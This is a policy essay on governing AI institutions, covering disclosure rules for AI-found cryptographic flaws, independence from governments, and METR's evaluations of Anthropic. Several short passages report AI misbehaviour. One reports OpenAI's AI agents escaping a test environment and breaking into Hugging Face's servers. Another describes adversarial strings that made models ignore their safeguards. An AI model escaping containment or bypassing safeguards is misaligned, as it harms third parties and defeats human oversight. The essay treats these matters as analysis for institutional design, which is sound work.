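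| What needs protecting | Planned date for the move | Protected by 5 June 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's critical systems | Before the companies' other systems | Probably |
| Their other systems | First half of 2027 | Mostly |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Not all |
| Encrypted messages that spies have already copied | None possible | No |

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives the British date and reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. Six months would therefore help well-prepared companies a great deal but slow-moving ones very little. It would not protect the copied messages, which spies could decrypt whenever they learned the method.

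### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations the model to find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

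The selected organizations therefore had about two months before the public got a comparable model with safeguards, and probably longer before anyone could download one without them. Open models typically lag by six to seven months, which would put such a release in October or November. But Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, so open models might take longer than usual to match it. Epoch AI was less sure that the model had made a practical difference to finding flaws, the ability defenders needed most.

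Attackers can also benefit from security fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model from August (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update. Turning a fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so this result does not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. But defenders who publish a fix before delivering it to users can lose part of their head start.

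Anthropic alone decided to restrict the model and who would get it. It could act quickly, and it knew more about the model than anyone else. But a hospital or a volunteer software project outside the program had no way to claim a place. An international body could have published its criteria, such as how many people depend on a piece of software, and reserved places for countries without large technology companies. It would probably have taken longer to choose, and each extra user would have added to the risk of a leak.

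Other developers have adopted similar restrictions. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A few days earlier, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If the warning is right, a short restriction is valuable only when the defenders who need the time hear about it.

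### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The companies told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses first. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the leading companies had been talking privately since the summer. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, confirmed the next day that it was valid.

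On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not name the affected algorithms or set a date for releasing the rest.

Withholding the methods seems right, because the weaknesses are in systems that people use every day and operators can make the same repair without understanding the attack. By contrast, the attacks Anthropic had published in July, on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher, didn't affect any system in use. Researchers could learn from them and reconsider HAWK before people depended on it, so publishing did a lot of good and little harm.

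The vagueness of the December warnings did cause problems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic had also published unrelated research on the newer standards two days before the government's warning, and it was unclear at first whether the warning was about that research. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but could not give all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince advised organizations to assume that anything using two of the most common kinds of encryption could be at risk. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, also fell sharply.

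The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks which encryption methods to find and remove, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Google and Mozilla also sped up their moves to newer encryption. A warning can therefore start repairs without revealing the attack, although rival researchers also learn from a public warning that there is something to find.

It is less clear who controlled the research. In *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly held back since October and Google since November. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company complied. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed such accounts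 on 8 December, but DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that it did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

According to the Reuters story, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic research, and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think controls on research would damage national security. They argue that foreign researchers would continue their work and defenders would learn of the findings later.

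The NSA has a conflict of interest here, because it protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. A weakness in cryptography that other countries use can be valuable to the agency until they learn of it. There is no sign that the NSA delayed the warning for this reason, and it has urged operators to upgrade faster, but other governments cannot check whether it did. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, report that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of European systems.

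An international body could have warned all its members at the same time and had a few experts from several countries confirm the discovery. It should have shown the method only to those experts and told members only what to replace, since many member governments have spy agencies too. The experts could also have considered whether to name the affected algorithms. Naming them would have helped operators decide what to upgrade first, but it would also have narrowed attackers' search.

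Such a body would need a right to receive these reports. Without one, a company could tell only its own government about a weakness, leaving the body to learn about it from the news.

### The bird-flu papers

Scientists and governments had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

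In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise. It wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

That proved difficult because health officials around the world wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and any list of approved recipients would have been long. Countries that had contributed virus samples also expected to see the results. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favored publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for restricted sharing.

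The board reversed itself on 30 March, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence that the details could help with surveillance. The revised papers made clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly to the ferrets than many people had feared. The board supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier also had to get an export license from the Dutch government before sending the final version to *Science*. The papers appeared in May and June.

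The board's first decision may have been reasonable. The delay gave the authors time to correct misunderstandings and the US government time to write a policy on risky research. But the board recommended redaction before anybody had worked out how to share the redacted part with the people trying to prevent a pandemic, who needed it most.

The main difference from the cryptographic weaknesses is that defenders here need to know the secret. A health official watching for a mutation has to know what it is, but an engineer can replace a weak cipher without knowing how to break it, so keeping the method of attack secret does much less harm.

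The dispute also shows how national decisions can conflict. An American board, a Dutch licensing office and an international meeting all had some influence over the same paper, but none could settle the matter for everyone. A joint laboratory's charter could at least name a single decision-maker for its own work.

### Evidence that openness improves safety

Cryptography also provides some of the best evidence for openness. Experts trust a cipher after many people have tried and failed to break it, which requires a public design. The attack on HAWK is a good example of how this helps. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world was still choosing its new standards. In the best case, he wrote, people would gain real confidence in the standards that survive.

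Publication deadlines also seem to make companies fix software faster. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they fix it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. Google's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that developers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Other factors may have contributed, but companies that know the publication date have a reason to hurry.

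There is also direct evidence from AI. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to find strings of characters that made a model ignore its safeguards. Their method needed access to the model's internal calculations, which closed models do not provide. But many of the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, so these companies could no longer assume that hiding the weights protected their models. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

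The same experiment shows why this evidence is weaker for weights than for ciphers and software. The open models that helped the researchers would have helped an attacker just as much, and nobody could update every copy afterwards. Most open releases also leave out information outsiders need to check them thoroughly. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A joint laboratory could improve safety considerably by publishing that account, even if it kept the model's weights secret, as long as the data were not dangerous.

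### The clauses of a publication rule

A charter could put all this into five clauses. The periods are suggestions that member states should be able to change by supermajority as the lag of open models changes.

1. The default is to publish. This covers safety findings, evaluation results, training methods and weights, and anyone who wants to withhold something must show that publishing it would add more harm than benefit.
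2. The organization may withhold only the part that would cause the harm, apart from personal data and other people's trade secrets. Embarrassment, lost income and national prestige are not valid reasons. If it withholds a flaw in something people use, it must tell those who can repair it in all member countries at the same time.
3. The director may delay anything for 30 days. After that, a panel of experts from different countries decides by majority vote. Nobody on the panel may work for an intelligence agency or an AI developer. The panel publishes its decision and as much of its reasoning as it safely can.
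4. Secrecy ends after 90 days for training methods, and after six months for flaws that people are still repairing, unless two thirds of the panel vote to renew it. For weights, the panel must compare the model with the best open ones every 90 days. It releases them only after a vote, because a missed deadline should not put a dangerous model on the internet. When the organization withholds a document, it publishes a hash of it, so that the authors can later prove what they found and when.
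5. Staff members, member states and outside researchers can appeal to a second panel, which sees the full evidence under a duty of secrecy and decides within 30 days. They can appeal against publication as well as against secrecy, and the material stays secret until the second panel has decided.

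## Independence from governments

Experts can decide freely what to publish only if governments can't punish them for their decisions. CERN's Convention forbids staff to take instructions from governments, and most international organizations have a similar clause. But a government can influence an organization without instructing its staff. It can replace the director, withhold funding or outvote other members. It can also refuse visas, lend the organization staff who remain loyal to their government, or have an embarrassing paragraph deleted from a report. The organization needs a separate rule for each of these methods.

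### Dismissing the director

The best-known test came in 2002 at the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani had led it since 1997, and in May 2000 its member states unanimously gave him a second term, until May 2005. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, to call on him to resign. Seventeen states voted in favor, five against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two thirds of all the council's members.

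The United States then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count toward the required two-thirds majority (Brugger, 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

Support for dismissing Bustani had hardly grown between the two votes. The 17 states in favor were 41% of the Executive Council, and the 48 in favor at the special session were 42% of the 113 states that OPCW (2002) counted there. Fifteen of the 113 had lost their votes by not paying their dues, according to a Sun Journal news report, but excluding them raises the share only to 49%. CERN requires two thirds of all member states to dismiss a Director-General, and Bustani would have kept his job under that rule.

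The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging the money, and said the OPCW would carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed "chronic underfunding". Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, shows that Britain and other large contributors had already protested in February 2001 about cuts to inspections. But the United States also objected to Bustani's policies, including an offer to lend inspectors to the UN bodies responsible for Iraq. Bustani said he had been "too independent" for some people in Washington.

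The Chemical Weapons Convention had no rule on removing the director, and the decision cited only a "lack of confidence", so the member states never had to agree on which complaint was decisive.

Bustani took the case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal in Geneva, which hears employment disputes for many international organizations. The OPCW argued that its director was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the judges replied that the ban on outside instructions covers the director as well as the inspectors, so he was an international civil servant like them.

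In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that a fixed term protects a director's independence only if member states cannot end it whenever they like. The law-journal commentary *Casenote* suggests that the ruling may have taken the law in a new direction, because lawyers disagree about whether judges can review the actions of an organization's highest political body. Bustani received his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and by then a new director had led the OPCW for a year.

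The ruling compensated Bustani, but it came too late to protect the organization. An AI charter should therefore list the grounds for dismissal, such as serious misconduct, and require a tribunal to review the case before a dismissal takes effect. The deputy could take over in the meantime. The European Central Bank has a stricter rule, under which only the EU's highest court can remove a member of the bank's Executive Board.

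The bank's board members also serve a single eight-year term, so they never need governments to reappoint them. This protects them because governments can refuse someone a second term more easily than they can dismiss them. In the same month as Bustani's removal, Robert Watson, the American-based chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), lost re-election after the US government backed another candidate. No tribunal could have helped him, because nobody had broken a contract.

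### Withholding money

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implied it would not pay the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, and some people suspected that other countries voted against him to preserve the US funding. After the vote, a US official said the government would speed up its late payments.

The usual penalty for not paying is losing the right to vote, which is a weak penalty for a large contributor. Under CERN's Convention, a member loses its vote when its debt exceeds its contributions for the current and previous years combined. Germany contributes about 250 million Swiss francs a year, so it could withhold roughly 500 million, or 40% of CERN's annual income from members, and still vote. If it withheld more, it would lose its one vote out of 25.

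A charter can further protect the organization's independence by making it less dependent on any one payer. CERN's Council can cap the share of a program's cost that any member has to pay. A reserve of half a year's budget could also replace a missing 22% contribution for more than two years, and by then the government that stopped paying might have left office.

Losing a large member's contribution is much easier to survive for an organization with a small budget. When the United States stopped contributing to the IPCC in 2017, other governments made up the difference, because the panel's authors are unpaid and it spends only several million francs a year. The laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed would cost at least €10 billion a year. Replacing a member's 22% share would take at least €2.2 billion, and few governments could find that much at short notice. An assessor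 or a small inspectorate can therefore risk offending a large member more easily than a joint laboratory can.

### Voting power

Governments that contribute more money usually want more votes. MacAskill proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes, following the example of Intelsat, the satellite organization, where the country started with 60.1%.

According to Forethought, votes depended on expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. They included long-distance calls within a country, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii raised the US share. New members would dilute everyone's share of the votes, but the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

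For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including those on the budget, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with only those three allies, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

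In practice, most decisions were unanimous. The United States may have bargained until everyone was satisfied, since it wanted the project to look like a joint effort and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. Or the others may have seen no point in voting against something they couldn't stop. The voting record doesn't show which explanation is right, because proposals that the United States disliked may never have reached a vote.

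Intelsat's later history is better evidence that a powerful state will sometimes give up control. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US vote at 40% and began to move management of the satellites from COMSAT, a company the US government had set up, to Intelsat itself. The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and it stayed in on the new terms.

By then, however, it had little left to lose. It had achieved its two aims, which were to build a global system before the Soviet Union did and to choose the type of satellite. All sides had also expected its technical lead to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to accept such a bargain or to keep it.

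### CERN and Russia

Equal votes stop one large state from controlling an organization, but they also let a majority of members act against a single country, as CERN's members did after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

At an extraordinary meeting on 8 March 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes. The vote required the support of two thirds of all member states, or 16 of the 23 at the time (CERN, 2022). On 25 March the Council also stopped CERN from taking on newcomers from institutes in Russia and its ally Belarus.

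In June 2022, CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) announced that the Council intended to let the cooperation agreement with Russia lapse. These agreements renew automatically every five years unless one side gives six months' notice. The Council confirmed its decision in December 2023, and the agreements were to end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023).

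Before the war, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). In September 2024, CERN expected the end of the agreement to affect some 500 people, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). Two months later, fewer than 350 still had a Russian affiliation, and most of them did not live near Geneva, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

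CERN excluded institutes rather than nationalities, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could stay. About 90 scientists found new employers in Europe or the United States. Some of them had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's payments of 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments and equipment worth 50 million francs.

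The Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. In June 2024 the Council decided not to end that agreement (Gianotti, 2024, *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*), so it continued past its expiry date of 27 January 2025. The restrictions from March 2022 still apply. Existing work can go on, but the two sides may not start new projects, and only scientists who were already involved may take part.

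Critics think the exception defeats the purpose of the break. Physics Today reports that Russia provides nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees, and that Vladimir Putin visited in June 2024 for a meeting on defense. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, told the magazine that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions for acquiring or trying to acquire goods for the Russian military. Supporters answer that the exception keeps one channel open for after the war.

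JINR fared better even though CERN's June 2022 resolution on it needed only a simple majority of the states voting, while the resolution on Russia needed two thirds of all members. JINR's legal status as an international organization seems to have helped, although one country provides most of its funding. An AI charter could avoid this problem by treating a partner as a national institute if a single government provides more than half of its funding.

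People disagree about whether the episode showed CERN to be independent. Chatham House cites the suspension as evidence that equal votes give some protection against the actions of individual states. Altmann and colleagues call it a surrender of independence to political leaders. They say that scientists had never faced such sanctions without an order from the UN Security Council, and that CERN's only earlier exclusion, of Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, followed such an order.

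Both are right, because they address different risks. One vote per state protects CERN from any single member, but not from most members acting together. The ban on instructions didn't help Russia's scientists either, since the governments acted through the Council, as the Convention allows. A charter meant to protect scientists from such decisions would need an explicit rule, such as one requiring a Security Council order before the organization excludes a country. But each permanent member of the Security Council can veto such an order, so under that rule Russia could have blocked its own exclusion.

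Full membership gives a country more protection. Russia is one of the seven members of the ITER fusion project and still had a role there in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports. Russia is hard to exclude because ITER relies on its technology, and the same would be true of a country that supplied an AI laboratory's chips or electricity.

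Excluding a country from an AI laboratory would also achieve less if the country already had copies of the models. CERN could let departing students keep their data because a year's access to particle collisions threatens nobody. An AI laboratory that expects its membership to change should give members access to its models through its own servers, so that it can cut off that access later.

### Hosts and borrowed staff

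The country that hosts an organization's headquarters can exert pressure that other members cannot, because it controls the borders, the police and the power supply. Organizations usually protect themselves with an agreement with the host. Under its 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States must let in people who have business at the UN in New York.

In 1988, despite its headquarters agreement with the UN, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video instead. The UN could hear both men only because it had alternatives to an appearance in New York.

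An AI laboratory can't move a data center for a week, but it could keep a second site in another country with a copy of the organization's records and enough computing power to continue the most important work. The second site might also hold the encrypted model weights, with the key split among several members as in MacAskill's plan. An inspectorate could move more easily, because it mostly needs to move people and files.

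Governments can also gain influence over an organization by lending it staff. The UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying their salaries. This gave the commission skilled people quickly, but in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its work to spy on the Iraqi government, which had long accused the inspectors of spying. The reports badly damaged the commission's credibility, and in December 1999 the UN replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees.

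An AI inspectorate should follow the later model and pay all its own inspectors. National AI institutes already employ many of the people it needs, so it will be tempted to borrow them. It could accept borrowed experts for work such as designing tests, as long as they never see a company's secrets or decide whether anyone has broken the rules. It should also forbid governments to top up the salaries of their nationals on its staff, since the extra pay can make them loyal to those governments as well as to the inspectorate.

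### Three ways to write an assessment

Governments that want to influence a scientific assessment body focus on its authors and the text of its reports. Three existing bodies give governments very different amounts of control over both.

The IPCC gives governments the most influence. Governments and other organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. The authors write long chapters and a short summary. Governments then go through the summary line by line and must approve each sentence by consensus. Authors attend to make sure the revised summary stays consistent with the chapters.

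This procedure makes it hard for a government to insert a false statement, but governments can remove true ones fairly easily. In Berlin in April 2014, governments discussed the part of a summary that dealt with international cooperation on climate change. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the work on the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that they agreed only after deleting almost 75% of the text, including anything that made even one government uncomfortable. The chapter kept the deleted material, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

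In return, governments find it harder to dispute a summary that their own delegates have approved. That is valuable in climate negotiations, where nearly 200 countries need a common starting point. It would be less useful for AI, because many of the most important findings concern particular companies, and most of the leading companies are in two countries. Either country could block a sentence about its own companies. Approval also takes time. The IPCC publishes its main reports every six or seven years, and through 2025 its members repeatedly failed to agree on a schedule for the next ones.

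Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the chair and the expert writers decide the final text. This makes annual publication possible. The weak point is the report's dependence on the British government, which appointed the chair and provides the secretariat. No treaty requires this support, so a future British government could end it.

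The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI falls between the two. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel writes a yearly report that is meant to inform policy without recommending any, and governments discuss the report but do not approve its wording. In the resolution, governments limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes the most sensitive subject.

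| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | A bureau that governments elect | The chair, whom Britain appointed | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who has the last word on the text? | Governments and authors together, for the summary | The chair and the writers | The panel's members |
| Output in 2026 | Work on its next reports | Second edition, in February | Preliminary report, in July |
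| US position in 2026 | Announced its withdrawal in January | Declined to back the second edition | Voted against the list of members in February |

The United States rejected all three within a few weeks, including the IPCC, which it should have liked best if powerful states mainly wanted control over the text. The vote on the UN panel was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. That is an objection to the UN dealing with AI at all, and a right to edit the panel's reports would not have answered it.

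This evidence comes from one administration, and earlier US governments supported both the IPCC and the first edition of the AI report. China and many American allies voted for the UN panel, although they cannot edit its findings. But the pattern gives a new assessor little reason to offer governments line-by-line approval in the hope of keeping a reluctant member. The assessor could instead let governments comment on drafts, without the power to remove sentences, and publish the comments with the authors' replies.

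### Neutral experts or open political control

People who design AI organizations disagree about how independent from governments they should be. Some want neutral experts to run the whole organization, because they expect politicians to favor their own countries' companies and suppress bad news. Others think governments will interfere anyway and should have to do it openly.

Petropoulos and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, take the second view, and their board of national representatives is meant to keep governments from exerting influence through informal channels. They also accept that too much interference can damage an institution, citing the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council. Their solution follows the European Space Agency, where the member states' council decides on strategy and the director general runs the agency. As an unusual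 safeguard, they would require a supermajority to approve each country's representative. This would help keep out people whom the other members distrust, but a hostile majority could also deny a country the representative it wants.

CERN's break with Russia supports the case for openness. The governments voted under known rules and published their reasons, and the scientists had more than two years' warning. Anyone who thought the decision was wrong knew who was responsible. If the same governments had privately pressured the Director-General to stop renewing Russian contracts, the result might have been similar, but nobody could have challenged the decision.

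The Bustani case shows that giving governments seats on a board does not stop them from applying pressure in private. Member states governed the OPCW openly, and the United States had a vote like every other member. Even so, the United States and four allies began by privately asking Brazil to help get Bustani to leave, and the threat over money was never part of any motion. A charter could make this kind of pressure more visible by requiring the director to record every approach from a government about a particular inspection, finding or employee, and to publish the record each year.

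Putting experts in charge gives an organization only limited independence from governments, because somebody has to appoint and pay the experts. Robert Watson was a respected scientist, but governments replaced him as chair of the IPCC without changing any of its reports. The more power the experts have, the more a government gains by influencing their selection.

It therefore makes more sense to divide the decisions between governments and experts than to give them all to one group. Governments should openly decide the budget, the membership and the program, since these are political choices and taxpayers bear the cost. Experts should decide questions of fact, such as whether a training run broke the limit, how dangerous a model is and what the evidence shows. Governments could decline to act on a finding, but they could not change it, and they could stop its publication only under the organization's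 rule on dangerous information. Releasing a powerful model involves both kinds of question, so experts should estimate the danger and publish what they safely can before the governments vote.

An independent organization can still lose the support of a powerful state, as the OPCW did by Bustani's account. But American support seems to have depended more on whether the United States wanted the work done than on how much control it had. It accepted a smaller vote at Intelsat when the organization served its purposes, and left the IPCC even though it could block any sentence in the summaries. An inspectorate has the hardest position, because even a state that wants inspections will dislike a finding against one of its own companies. The inspectorate's reserve fund and rules on dismissal should be in place before the first such finding, because agreeing on them afterwards will be much harder.

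## Independence from AI companies

AI companies can influence an international organization because they control things it needs for its work, even though they have no vote in its council and cannot dismiss its director.

### What a public body needs from companies

An assessor or inspectorate can't judge a model properly without using it. Leading companies have promised to let selected researchers test their models, but Chatham House doubts that such promises mean much without legal requirements.

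AI companies can also attach conditions to access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. For its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR also relied heavily on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. A company can influence a finding by choosing which figures to share, even if it requests no changes to the text.

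Testing takes a lot of computing power. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses many free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. An evaluator that builds its research around free tokens risks losing them when it publishes a harsh report.

Companies and public bodies also want to hire the same people. Chatham House reports a worry that safety researchers will notice fewer risks if they work far from the leading companies. But evaluators who work inside a company meet possible future employers every day, which could make them less independent.

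Some evaluators also earn money from the companies they assess. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but admits that pooled or government funding would be better. A month after the announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need, among other things, independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture has many other customers and could do without Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to avoid losing Anthropic's business.

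### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest recent test of an evaluator's independence is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

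METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR reported that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that confidential details could help other developers go faster.

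Readers could examine METR's analysis of benchmark scores, which found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which METR thought fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. From the published analysis alone, the acceleration could be anywhere from slight to almost threefold.

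METR's overall judgment also rested on evidence that readers could not see, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter because they could stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found none that would, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so a government that wanted to act on this finding would have to trust METR.

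Readers at least know where the gaps are, because METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but considered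 it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a check METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Dropping a check can hide more than a redaction does, because the evaluator never gets a finding to publish.

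Job offers and future access could have affected METR's judgment too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions.

METR criticizes companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But outsiders cannot tell whether METR has held back other criticisms.

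The terms of access have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage, though Anthropic did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's, with no company veto over what they publish.

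Anthropic redacted a great deal from the November assessment but nothing from an earlier review that it could have vetoed. This is probably because the earlier reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to reveal. Redaction rules therefore matter more as evaluators get deeper access. Anthropic also granted its new terms voluntarily and could make them stricter again.

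### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need company staff to speak to them freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

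Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

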